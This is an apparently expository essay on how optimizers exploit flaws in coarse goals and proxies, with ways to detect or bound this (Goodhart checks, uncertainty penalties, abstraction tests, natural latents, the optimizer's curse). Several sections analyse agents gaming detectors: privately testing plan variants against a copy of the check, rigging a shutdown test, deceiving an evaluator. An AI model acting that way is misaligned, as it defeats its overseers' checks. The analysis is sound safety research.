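Armstrong proposes that a system become cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters a lot. Human answers are slow and expensive to get, so these are also good times to ask people what they meant. But people can't always answer. If Homer had programmed an AI system to increase people's honor, he would probably have thought of honor as a single thing. The concept has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity and much else, and Homer might have had no settled view about which of them to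 increase.

### Applying the test to the house

In the four-room house, the owner asked for a mean temperature of 20 degrees. The planner's finer model has a temperature for each room, so the planner could consider other simple readings of the request, such as 20 degrees in the coldest room or 20 degrees in the bedroom, which we take to be room B.

| Rooms A, B, C, D | Mean | Coldest room | Bedroom | Largest gap |
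|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 20, 20, 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| 26, 18, 18, 18 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The gap grows as the plans become more dangerous, even though the planner has no information about pipes. If the owner required approval for any plan with a gap above 3 degrees, the cheapest plan that needed no approval would keep room A at 29 and the others at 17, and would cost 182. The optimizer stops at the threshold, just as it would stop at a restriction.

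The test works only because the planner's model includes the separate rooms. If the model contained only the mean, every interpretation of the request would refer to the mean, so the interpretations could not differ.

### Two kinds of event

In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Koen Holtman objected that it conflates moving out of distribution, which happens to a classifier, with refinement, which a learning system does to itself. He imagines a classifier for images of 100 by 100 pixels that is trained on black cats and white dogs and learns to sort the animals by color. When it is shown white cats and black dogs, it is outside its training distribution and makes mistakes, but its features are still the same pixels and it has not refined its model.

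Armstrong asked why the distinction between a change in the world and a bad refinement matters, since lessons from one case may apply to the other. Holtman answered that they call for different prevention. Designers can prepare for a change in the world by improving the system's surroundings or helping it detect the change, while they can address a bad refinement by altering the learning process. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off.

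An optimizer that leaves the region where its coarse model is valid is a case of the first event. The planner overheats room A without learning anything new about houses, so a detector that runs only when the planner revises its model would miss the failure. The comparison between readings of the goal therefore has to run on every plan.

Holtman prefers to prevent rewards from splintering by defining them only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts. No later refinement can make such a reward ambiguous. It can still be the wrong reward, since holding a match near a thermostat satisfies a goal about the thermostat's reading. Holtman also thinks that measures of uncertainty are very good at suppressing many kinds of failure but won't catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that he regards detection as a matter of degree.

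### Lava that the designer never mentioned

Armstrong notes that his proposal closely resembles *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than as an order. The designer chose the reward with a particular training environment in mind, so it is evidence of what they want in that environment and may mean little elsewhere.

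The robot applies Bayes' rule to possible true rewards w:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | w) × P(w).

The first factor on the right is large if the written reward leads to behavior in the training environment that scores well under w. If that environment contains no lava, rewards that differ only in how they value lava explain the designer's choice equally well, so they all remain possible.

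The experiments take place in a grid called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. She writes a reward that works well on a training map without lava, and Rob then has to cross a map with lava. Combining this reasoning with cautious planning gave Rob an incentive to stay away from the unforeseen terrain. In two of the four versions, Rob had an indicator for each type of terrain. In the other two, Alice had built no indicator for lava and Rob worked from raw observations, but he still avoided it.

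A small example shows why the caution is essential. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point. A short route has 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a long route has 9 steps and no lava. Rob considers it equally likely that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −25 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 15 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
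| Worst case | −25 | −9 |

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava still walks through it if it maximizes average reward, but takes the longer route around it if it maximizes worst-case reward.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to calculate a cautious policy, including taking the worst case for each state, taking it for each whole route, and comparing every state with some reference. A reference is useful because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which route is best. If one possible reward gave every route 100 points fewer than the others do, it would supply the worst case for every route, and the robot would ignore the other rewards. Measuring each route against a reference route under the same reward cancels the constant.

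Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain that is harmless or useful. If the new squares were a paved shortcut, Rob would still take the long route. Armstrong calls the method extremely conservative for this reason, but unlike a quantilizer, it is conservative only where the training environment left the reward unclear.

The method also needs lava to look different from dirt. If the two produced the same observations, all the rewards that fit the training map would assign the lava the same value, and Rob would walk across it.

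### Disagreement among learned models

The same idea applies to predictions. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions out during training. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train several neural networks on the same records to predict what each action will do. In MOPO, each network also outputs a margin of error, and MOPO reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the widest margin. In MOReL, if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the planner treats the action as leading to a halt with a very low reward. Both methods discourage plans that rely on situations the records barely cover.

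Comparing the networks' predictions reveals only errors that the networks don't share. In the earlier example of model insufficiency, the true relationship was G = M − 0.01M², and the regulator had seen only values of M between 0 and 5. Suppose the regulator fits three straight lines to noisy samples from that range and gets slopes of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. At M = 100, the lines predict 95, 96 and 97. The true value is 0, so each prediction is off by at least 95, even though the predictions differ from each other by at most 2.

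Suppose the regulator instead fits curves of the form M + cM², and the noise allows values of c from −0.02 to 0. These curves differ by at most 0.5 within the observed range, but at M = 100 their predictions range from −100 to 100. The disagreement is now a clear warning, but the regulator sees it only by including nonlinear models, which requires suspecting in advance that the relationship might not be straight.

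If five models each had an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad state, all five would overrate only one bad state in 100,000. But errors are far from independent in networks trained on the same records with the same design, and a planner that avoids states where the models disagree will favor the bad states that all the models overrate.

A detector can also assume a limit on how wrong the proxy is. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward. A commenter on their work objects that the classic failures don't stay within any such limit. The commenter gives the example of Soviet nail factories, which were rewarded for the number of nails they made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. By then, the count no longer approximated what the planners wanted. An angle estimated from ordinary factories would have been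 wrong when it was needed.

### Holding back part of the goal

Machine learning has a standard way to detect solutions that exploit the details of their target. Engineers set aside some of their data as a *validation set* and train only on the rest. If a model also does well on the validation set, it has probably learned something general. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025), Jeremy Gillen suggests doing the same with goals.

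People can test a goal by specifying it several times over and withholding some of the specifications from the optimizer. Gillen's example is copying a strawberry accurately down to its cells. People could describe the copy itself, through photographs from several angles, the chemical composition of each tiny volume, and the number and location of its cells. They could describe acceptable plans, for example by limiting energy use and forbidding self-copying microscopic machines. They could also describe consequences, such as laboratory test results and a lack of effects outside the room. They might withhold the conditions on cells, self-copying machines and outside effects. If the resulting plan also meets the withheld conditions, that is good evidence that it has no hidden trick. If not, the goal is unsafe and someone has to rework it.

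In the house example, the owner could give the planner the mean temperature and the cost, but hold back the condition that water comes out of every tap. The plan that overheats room A immediately fails that condition. The owner has to think of the taps, but doesn't have to decide how to weigh running water against the heating bill.

Gillen points out two weaknesses in the check. People could keep adjusting the goal until some plan passed, which amounts to training on the validation set. More seriously, a planner with information about the check will search for ways to get past it.

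To address the second weakness, he proposes an agent with the conditional goal "if g is correctly specified, pursue g; otherwise, shut down". The agent tests the condition by simulating a planner that pursues only g and has no information about the check, then examining whether the simulated plan meets the held-back conditions. The scheme depends on keeping knowledge of the check out of the simulation, and on the agent treating the condition as a fact to discover, like a past event, rather than something it can change. As a safeguard, the designers could make the agent value shutdown more than g, so that if it did rig the test, it would do so in favor of shutting down.

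One commenter argued that there is no principled difference between a clever unexpected solution and an exploited loophole, since people call it the first when they are pleased and the second when they aren't. Anything that blocks loopholes would then also block good ideas. Gillen replied that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that a check made up only of things people really want can detect this. In a more detailed answer, the commenter distinguished wishes from expectations. In Gillen's second example, a robot has to bring someone coffee, and one held-back condition is that it boils the water in the kitchen kettle. That is an expectation, since few people care about it for its own sake, and it would rule out a better way to heat water. A condition that people do want does no harm even if it seems redundant, and if a plan violates it, whoever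 wrote the goal should start again. Gillen agreed and conceded that his post might have leaned too far toward expectations.

Another objection was that the agent might have a motive to influence the test. Gillen compared the agent to a patient who doesn't tamper with a medical test because they need the true result to decide what to do next. The commenter answered that the patient finds the result useful because they want to be healthy, and that an agent has the same use for the truth about its goal only if it already wants what people want. If the agent prefers some plans to others and has consistent preferences about shutting down, it will generally prefer either passing or failing the test and may try to influence the result. Gillen thinks the conditional goal itself makes the truth useful. They did not settle this, and nobody in the discussion reported an experiment.

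A third participant suggested choosing the plan in an imagined copy of the world where the AI system's code contains no check. Gillen saw little difference between this and his own scheme. The participant also warned that a plan that edits the system's own code might be harmless in the imagined world, but the same keystrokes could delete part of the check in the real one.

### Testing whether a coarse model is valid

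All of these detectors need a way to tell when a coarse model is wrong. Méloux and colleagues compared over thirty measures used for this. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, predators and prey, spreading heat, a magnet, a gene network, a small transformer (the kind of neural network used in language models) and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. For each system, they wrote a fine model, a correct coarse model and the map between them, and then broke something, for example by reversing a rule or adding noise. To count as good, a measure had to give an error of at most 0.10 for the valid version and at least 0.15 for the broken one.

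Measures that compare outputs under ordinary conditions often failed, and one of the test cases shows why. In the fine system, an input x produces m = 2x, and m produces z = m + 3. The wrong coarse model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them. But if someone sets m to 6 directly, the system produces z = 9 and the coarse model predicts z = 7.

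Only measures based on interventions reliably separated valid from invalid models, and the best of them also tested *unmapped variables*, the fine details that a coarse model leaves out. Leaving a detail out amounts to claiming that it makes no difference, so the test disturbs these details at random and checks whether the coarse result changes. In one example, y copies m in the coarse model, but the fine system sets y to 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two omitted switches is on. Both switches are normally off, so the coarse model is always right until someone flips one of them. Measures that did not disturb the switches found no error, however many interventions they sampled.

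This test suits exceptional realizations, which depend on neglected details. However, most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables, so the evidence for the test comes mainly from small constructed cases. For the gas, the researchers count the positions and velocities of the 128 particles as internal workings of the simulator. Each run starts from a regular lattice and lets the gas settle, so the benchmark includes no deliberately arranged states, such as one with all the particles in the left half of the box.

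The gas results do show that a measure of this kind can track, in terms of coarse variables, the edge of the region where a law is valid. The ideal gas law's error in predicting pressure was only 0.02 at low density and grew steadily as the density rose. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the particles, kept its error below 0.05 up to a higher density, but both laws failed almost completely beyond a certain density. They also failed at low temperatures, where the particles clump together, and had errors between 0.54 and 0.59 when the gas was not in equilibrium.

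### Averages, worst cases and the cost of finding errors

Each intervention gives a separate error, and someone has to combine them. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, take the maximum. In their toy model, the true chance of cancer is 12% for non-smokers and 62% for smokers, while a coarse model puts these chances at 20% and 70%. The distance between the true and predicted distributions is about 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers. Their error is therefore 0.077, where an average would be 0.069. With only two interventions, checking every one is easy. (Zennaro and colleagues also warn that a coarse model can achieve a worst-case error of zero by merging everything into a single value, so they add a penalty for lost information.)

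Méloux and colleagues average the error over interventions instead of taking the maximum, because samples can estimate an average but easily miss a maximum. They also prove that when a model is coarsened in two steps, the total average error is at most the sum of the average errors from each step. If a middle-level model has an average error of 0.02 relative to the fine one, and the coarse model has 0.03 relative to the middle one, the coarse model's average error relative to the fine one is at most 0.05. The proof uses a particular measure of distance and assumes that the interventions at each level follow matching distributions. An optimizer that picks unusual interventions violates that assumption.

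The researchers tested how many interventions it takes to find an error in a coarse model, using transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The wrong coarse model gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest, which happens in one list in ℓ for lists of length ℓ. Detecting the error with 95% reliability took roughly 2.5ℓ interventions, regardless of the size of the network.

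If an error occurs in a small fraction p of interventions, finding it with 95% reliability takes about 3/p random tests. For example, an error that occurs once in a million interventions takes about 3 million tests to find. The longest lists in the experiments had 15 numbers, so the experiments cover only errors that occur in at least 1 in 15 cases, but the rule also applies to rarer errors.

The fraction p depends on how the tester chooses the interventions. In another constructed case, a variable M can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. The wrong coarse model makes a mistake only when M is 1, so p is zero under ordinary inputs, and no number of tests with those inputs will find the mistake. A tester who sets M to each of its possible values finds it quickly.

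Méloux and colleagues recommend research on adaptive sampling, in which earlier results determine where to sample next. A tester of the house could go further and search for the four room temperatures that average 20 but differ most from that average. This search would find the plan with room A at 80. It would need a fine model good enough to show the failure, and it would have to be at least as thorough as the optimizer's search. With random testing, the optimizer can still reach errors that the tester had almost no chance of finding.

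### How much protection a detector gives

Like the membership test for a valid region, a detector that misses 1% of exceptional states lets a random search try about 100 times as many states at the same risk, provided that its misses are unrelated to the score. The table adds such a detector to the example where one state in a million scores 6 but is worth nothing. The detector in the table rejects no typical states.

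| Candidates | Chance of an exceptional winner, no detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 9.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 91% | 57% |

With a million candidates, the detector raises the average true value of the winner from 1.8 to about 4.8.

Now suppose the misses do depend on the score. Say 99% of the exceptional states score only 2 and the detector catches all of them, while the other 1% score 6 and it catches none. It still misses 1% of exceptional states overall, but it gives practically no protection, because the states it catches would almost never have been selected anyway. Testing it on a random sample of exceptional states would give the same 99% accuracy in both situations.

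An optimizer can produce this dependence by trying again whenever a plan fails. Suppose it has found one harmful type of plan with many variants, and each variant has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one escapes is 63% with 100 variants and 95% with 300. The 3/p rule for finding errors in a coarse model also applies to finding errors in a detector.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. If the owner allows only five plans before shutting the project down, the chance that one of these variants gets through is at most 5%. The limit also has to count plans produced after people rewrite the goal following a failure and run the optimizer again. The limit offers no protection if the optimizer has its own copy of the detector, because it can then try the variants privately and submit only one that passes.

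## When coarse variables withstand optimization

A strong optimizer will not always find exceptional realizations when nothing stops it, although restrictions, penalties and detectors are all designed on the assumption that it will. Some coarse variables are accurate in every state that an optimizer can reach. Some researchers hope to define other variables so precisely that no amount of search can break them, and some argue that a well-designed agent would not look for exceptions.

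### Scores that are accurate everywhere

Suppose a coarse score S(s) is within e of the true value V(s) for every state s that the optimizer can reach. Let s′ be the state with the highest score and s* the state with the highest true value. Then

V(s′) ≥ S(s′) − e ≥ S(s*) − e ≥ V(s*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no state scores higher than s′. Maximizing the score therefore loses at most 2e of true value. The loss comes close to 2e when the score is too low by e for the best state and too high by e for a much worse one. The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so it applies equally to a weak search, a strong search and a planner that constructs states directly.

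Suppose the owner of the four-room house wants the bedroom as warm as possible, but a program maximizes the mean temperature instead. If fans and open doors keep every room within 2 degrees of the mean, the bedroom will be at most 4 degrees colder than the warmest bedroom the program could have provided. But if the program controls each room separately, a room can be 60 degrees away from a mean of 20. The bound on the bedroom's shortfall is then 120 degrees, too large to be useful.

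The same limit on the average error doesn't prevent a large loss. Suppose a program picks the plan with the highest score from a million plans. The score is exactly right for all but one of them, and the best of these is worth 100. The remaining plan scores 101 but is worth −999,899. Its error is a million, so the average error over all the plans is 1. The program picks this plan and loses 999,999 compared with the best one. If the error had been at most 1 for every plan, it would have lost at most 2.

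A low average error gives some protection when the optimizer chooses among n candidates sampled from the distribution used to compute that average. The loss, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most the error on the chosen candidate plus the error on the best one. The loss therefore can't exceed the sum of all n errors, so the expected loss is at most n times the average error. With ten candidates and an average error of 1, the expected loss is at most 10. Like the union bound, this limit weakens as the number of candidates grows, and it does not apply to a planner that constructs a state instead of sampling one.

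### The same bound for a series of decisions

Errors can accumulate when an agent acts many times. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, extend the bound to an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. For each fine state and action, they consider the best total reward the agent can still obtain after taking that action. They merge two states only if these totals differ by at most δ for every action. The agent then finds the best policy for the merged states and follows it in the original problem. Whichever state it starts from, it loses at most

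2δ/(1 − γ)².

Their proof has three steps:

1. Merging states changes the estimated totals by at most δ at each step. Discounting and adding these changes gives δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ).
2. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. By the 2e argument, one such choice loses at most twice the error, or 2δ/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may lose this much at every step. Discounting and adding the losses divides by 1 − γ again.

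A coarse description is sometimes exact in this sense. In one of the test problems, an agent moves left, right or up through a grid 10 rows high and 4 columns wide, and earns rewards only at the top. All the cells in a row have the same prospects, so the agent can ignore which column it is in and keep 10 states instead of 40. No optimizer can exploit the omission, because the column doesn't affect the value of any action.

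For approximate descriptions, the guarantee is weak. Abel and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in all their experiments, which makes the bound 800δ. The total reward can't exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when δ is below 0.025. Performance was often better than this worst case, but in a task where a taxi delivers passengers, it dropped suddenly once the merging became too coarse. They explain that an agent earns no reward if it has lost the information it needs to reach the goal. On randomly generated problems, where many policies are nearly as good as the best one, performance declined smoothly.

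The condition is also hard to check. The researchers first solved the whole fine-grained problem to find out which states they could merge. Anyone who could do that for a real house would not need a coarse model to plan with. Their alternative merges states with similar immediate rewards and similar chances of moving to other merged states, but its bound grows with the number of fine states. With γ at 0.95, the bound is already about 1.5 million times δ for 100 states, and a system of 10²² molecules has vastly more states.

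Limiting what an optimizer can do may guarantee that a coarse variable stays accurate enough to use. If a planner must keep every room in a building between 15 and 25 degrees, no room can be more than 10 degrees from the mean. Testing gives a much weaker guarantee, because an error that affects a fraction p of states takes about 3/p random tests to find. The score being optimized must also reflect everything people value, not just the heating bill.

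### Definitions that leave no gap

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth uses the term *True Name* for a mathematical definition of a concept that keeps working however hard someone optimizes against it. He rejects the view that every measure is an imperfect proxy and must fail under enough pressure.

His example is a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. The designers make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an adversary still extracts information using fourth-order statistics, which depend on products of four signal values. The designers should instead have required zero *mutual information*, which would make the leaked signal statistically independent of the internal signals. An adversary could then learn nothing about them from the radio signal, no matter how clever the analysis.

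A simpler leak shows the difference between zero correlation and independence. Suppose an internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks X². The correlation between X and X² is zero, because the positive and negative values of X cancel. But X² reveals whether X is 0, so an eavesdropper learns, on average, 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in X. If the leaked signal were independent of X, anything an eavesdropper could compute from it would also be independent of X.

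Wentworth concedes that people sometimes find robust solutions without a precise theory. Competition and reputation led manufacturers to make good nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically. Cryptographers used the one-time pad, which combines each message with a random key of the same length, before anyone could prove that it was secure. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results. He argues that without a True Name, people might not discover such a mistake in an AI system until it was too late.

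His guarantee covers only the leaked radio signal. An adversary might instead measure the device's power consumption, listen to its components or bribe an engineer. The proof for the one-time pad likewise assumes that nobody uses a key twice. Someone who intercepts two messages encrypted with the same key can combine them so that the key cancels out, which reveals how the messages differ. Mutual information is still soundly defined in these cases, but the model it is applied to leaves something out. An optimizer that can act outside the model can exploit this omission, just as it could exploit details that a coarse variable omits if it could choose them.

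The guarantee also requires the mutual information to be exactly zero. Mutual information is an average over a probability distribution. If it is zero, the leaked signal reveals nothing in any situation that has a positive probability, but a small average can hide a serious leak in a rare situation. Suppose a device broadcasts its whole 128-bit key in one transmission out of a million and nothing in the others. The mutual information is only 0.000128 bits per transmission, but an adversary who learned how to trigger the fault would get the whole key at once.

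Nobody has found a True Name for a comfortable house or a healthy patient. Wentworth writes of a True Name for human values only "insofar as such a thing exists", and suggests that one for a related concept, such as doing what a person means, might serve instead. For any candidate, he would require researchers to show, by experiment and by proof, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

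### Concepts that different observers share

If some coarse variables are features of the world rather than habits of human thought, an AI system might use the same ones people do, and a request for "healthy trees" would be less likely to be misunderstood. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from signs that this convergence happens. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts the words could refer to. Neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks.

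Their theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the latent, the separate parts of the observed system are independent of one another.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Every sizable chunk of the gas has the same temperature, so someone can determine it from any chunk. Once they know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of another.

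Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies at least mediation. Anything that two parts of the system have in common must then appear in Bob's latent. Redundancy means both parts contain Alice's latent, so Bob's latent must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice wants this guarantee for every mediating latent Bob might use, hers has to be natural. For example, Bob could use the full description of one part as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from that part alone.

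The theorems tolerate small errors. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely, the two results disagree only about 1.8% of the time, so the majority result is nearly redundant. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias nearly determines the majority result.

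*The Telephone Theorem* gives an earlier argument for why a few variables summarize a gas so well. Wentworth compares the world to a game of Telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. Over many steps, information either passes on almost perfectly or disappears. In a box of gas, collisions scramble nearly every detail, while the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed. Long-term predictions can therefore use only these conserved quantities.

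Some coarse laws are robust because exceptional states soon disappear. If someone releases a gas from the left half of a container, the molecules spread out within a small fraction of a second, and the usual law then gives the right pressure. An optimizer that needs a lasting effect has to maintain the exceptional state or use it quickly. But the details may persist long enough to matter. In Hahn's spin echo, the sample's signal appeared to be lost, yet a single pulse restored half of it. A planner that controls a separate valve for each room can also keep the heat in one room for as long as necessary.

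Nate Soares of MIRI, who shares Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that every capable mind would use, published a critical review in March 2023. He objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only in the infinite limit, and that its conclusion is not the limit of any sensible result about finite systems. It therefore can't explain a concept like "window", since the world has finitely many windows. He found Wentworth's technical results suggestive but oversold. Wentworth replied that he had himself underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite cases. A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* also complained that it gives no method for finding the conserved quantities in a general system.

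The 2025 theorems answer part of this criticism, because they apply to as few as two observed variables and allow approximation. They don't answer Soares's other doubt. He expects that a definition loose enough to include windows will admit a great many natural concepts, and that each mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses.

The assumption that two agents agree about predictions is also fragile. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell found that the correspondence between the agents' latents can fail even when their models are extremely close in KL divergence. They explained in the comments that their counterexample grew out of an earlier one about how much optimization a single bit of observation can unlock. A commenter questioned whether two systems trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in the way the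 counterexample requires.

Probabilities differ only very slightly between a world without an optimizer and one where an optimizer might act. In ordinary houses, the mean temperature is roughly natural, since a thermometer in any room gives a good estimate of it. In the planner's house, a thermometer in room B reads 0 while the mean is 20. If such failures occur in one house in a million, and people record the mean as one of 100 possible values, the failures would add less than 0.00003 bits to the error in redundancy, even if a room's thermometer gave no information about the mean in those houses. The mean would still count as natural to an excellent approximation.

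According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a latent that stays approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, whatever their weights, is also approximately natural over each distribution separately. This result comes closer to covering optimizers, because one of the distributions could be over the states that an optimizer produces. But someone would have to know that distribution and include it in the check.

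These theorems cover states chosen by an optimizer only if the distribution already describes the optimizer's choices. A shared concept would not be enough by itself either, since the planner and the owner of the four-room house agreed completely on what a mean temperature is.

### Agents that do not search for the highest score

Alex Turner argued in late 2022 that people looking for scores without exploitable errors start from the wrong picture of an agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

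He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The son would then pick the plan she would rate highest out of all those he could think of, and if that plan didn't really involve hard work, he would deceive her. If she instead made him care about hard work itself, he would have no reason to look for ways to fool anyone's judgment, including his own.

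In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions, not a quantity the agent maximizes. Someone who loves candy has many habits and reactions that lead them toward it in different situations. If they lost one of these, such as salivating at the word "candy", they would still love candy. But if an agent maximizes an imperfect score, the maximum may be a state nobody wants.

Turner expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to protect itself against overrating bad plans. For example, an AI system that wants to make diamonds might consider simulating a hostile superintelligence for ideas. It can predict that the simulation might trick it into overrating a bad plan and so lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on better manufacturing methods instead. Turner grants that such an agent will sometimes choose a plan because it accidentally overestimated it, but he denies that the agent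 would deliberately seek out its largest errors.

Turner sketched a planner of this kind in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes, accepts the first one that it predicts will yield more diamonds, and repeats. A commenter objected that this looks like an ordinary optimizer with a score. Turner answered that the source of the suggestions matters, because a system rewarded for diamonds learns to suggest ways of making diamonds, while one trained to get high marks from an evaluator learns to suggest tricks that work on the evaluator. The commenter replied that the system's safety then depends on its training history, which the general distinction between the two kinds of agent leaves out. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the distinction.

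The amount of search still matters for Turner's planner. If one suggested change in a million is exceptional, then by the union bound, the chance of meeting an exception is at most 0.0005% in one round of five suggestions and at most 50% over 100,000 rounds. Turner expects a learned source of suggestions to produce exceptions much less often than random search would, but it might produce them much more often.

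Another commenter argued that Turner's picture only hides the conflict. If an AI system's concept of a diamond differs slightly from its designer's, the system can pursue diamonds as it understands them and still arrive at something that it considers a good idea but the designer would call a loophole. Others suspected that a sufficiently reflective agent would work out what its impulses have in common, adopt that as an explicit goal and maximize it. Turner agreed that some small changes in the strength of an agent's values could abruptly change its behavior, and he considers this an important danger.

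In February 2023, participants in another online discussion debated whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to withstand adversarial pressure. The person who started the discussion didn't see where this pressure would come from, since a system that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe. One participant answered that the pressure comes from planning. Many designs combine a network that rates outcomes, a network that generates possible actions, a model that predicts their effects and a search over possible futures. If the rating network wrongly gives some strange outcome an enormous rating, the search will tend to find that outcome. The participant said this doesn't apply to systems that only imitate human behavior, because they don't run such a search.

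Others replied, much as Turner had, that the whole agent uses the planning component as a tool. An agent that has good values in ordinary situations and is somewhat aware of its own weaknesses would not use its planner to search for those weaknesses. They cited humans as an example, since humans manage with judgment that a determined manipulator could defeat.

The most useful contribution distinguished two meanings of robustness. In the stronger sense, a proxy is robust if it still tracks the goal when someone deliberately tries to raise the proxy while lowering the goal. In the weaker sense, it is robust if selecting strongly for the proxy also selects comparably strongly for the goal. The weaker sense seems sufficient when nobody is hostile, unless the proxy and the goal compete for a limited resource. Maximizing the proxy then takes that resource from the goal, so even weak robustness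 may require protection against what looks like an adversary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model describes this situation.

Turner's argument is most persuasive when the agent's own estimates are wrong. A robot that understands the flaws in its world model has good reason not to exploit them, since doing so would defeat its own purposes. The planner in the four-room house makes no such mistake, so reflection would give it no reason to reject the lethal plan. Turner would instead want an agent that cares about a livable house. His argument doesn't settle whether training can produce such an agent, with a concept of "livable" that still fits when the agent considers unusual houses. He describes his account of how training might do this as speculative.

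### Discounting high estimates

An agent can also correct for its own errors by calculation. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose an agent estimates the values of several plans, with errors that average zero for each plan, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan, which on average equals the best plan's true value. The best plan's true value is in turn at least that of the plan the agent picked. On average, the picked plan is therefore worth less than its estimate, or at best the same. If three plans are all worth 0 and their estimates have standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 such plans, it averages 2.5.

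Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over how good plans are before it evaluates them, and combines this with each estimate. If true values and errors are both normal with mean zero, the corrected estimate is

estimate × (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of errors).

When true values and errors have equal variances, the correction halves every estimate. If the model is right, the agent will no longer be disappointed on average, but it will still choose the same plan because halving all the estimates doesn't change their order. The correction affects the choice only if the agent knows that some estimates are less reliable than others. In the following table, true values have a standard deviation of 1.

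| Plan | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Strange plan, error judged correctly | 6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Strange plan, error judged too small | 6 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

An agent that assumes it can judge all plans equally well picks a strange plan over an ordinary one, but it picks the ordinary plan if it knows that its estimates are poor for strange plans.

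To handle rare exceptions, the agent needs to know how often the coarse model fails and what the failures look like. In the earlier example, one state in a million scores 6 but is worth 0. The table shows what an agent should infer from a score between 5.9 and 6.1, depending on how common it believes such states are.

| Believed frequency of exceptions | Chance that the state is exceptional | Expected true value |
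|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9% | 0.008 |
| One in a billion | 44% | 3.4 |
| One in a trillion | 0.08% | 6.0 |

The agent in the top row has the correct prior, so it rejects these states and takes the best of the others. With ten million candidates, this gives it an average true value of about 5.3, compared with 0.06 for an optimizer that trusts the scores. In this example, the correction removes nearly all the harm. The agent in the bottom row also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it chooses the worthless states with almost complete confidence.

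An agent that knows how common exceptions are, but not how high they score, can still benefit by searching less. In this example, the average true value of the winner peaks at about 50,000 candidates, so the agent could stop there. One participant in the debate over Turner's essay described a similar agent. It predicts that a very wide search would find plans that its evaluator overrates, so it gives a low rating to the plan "search widely and take the highest score".

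Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a good prior and good estimates of how large the errors are. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, a wide search over possibilities will tend to find it. The corrected estimate is another score, so the 2e bound applies to it only if it is accurate for every plan the agent can choose, and past experience helps least with the rarest failures.

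Turner considers the curse tolerable in everyday life. In his example, someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the error will seldom be disastrous because they are comparing only a few sensible options. With three candidates, the average overestimate in the calculation above is 0.85.

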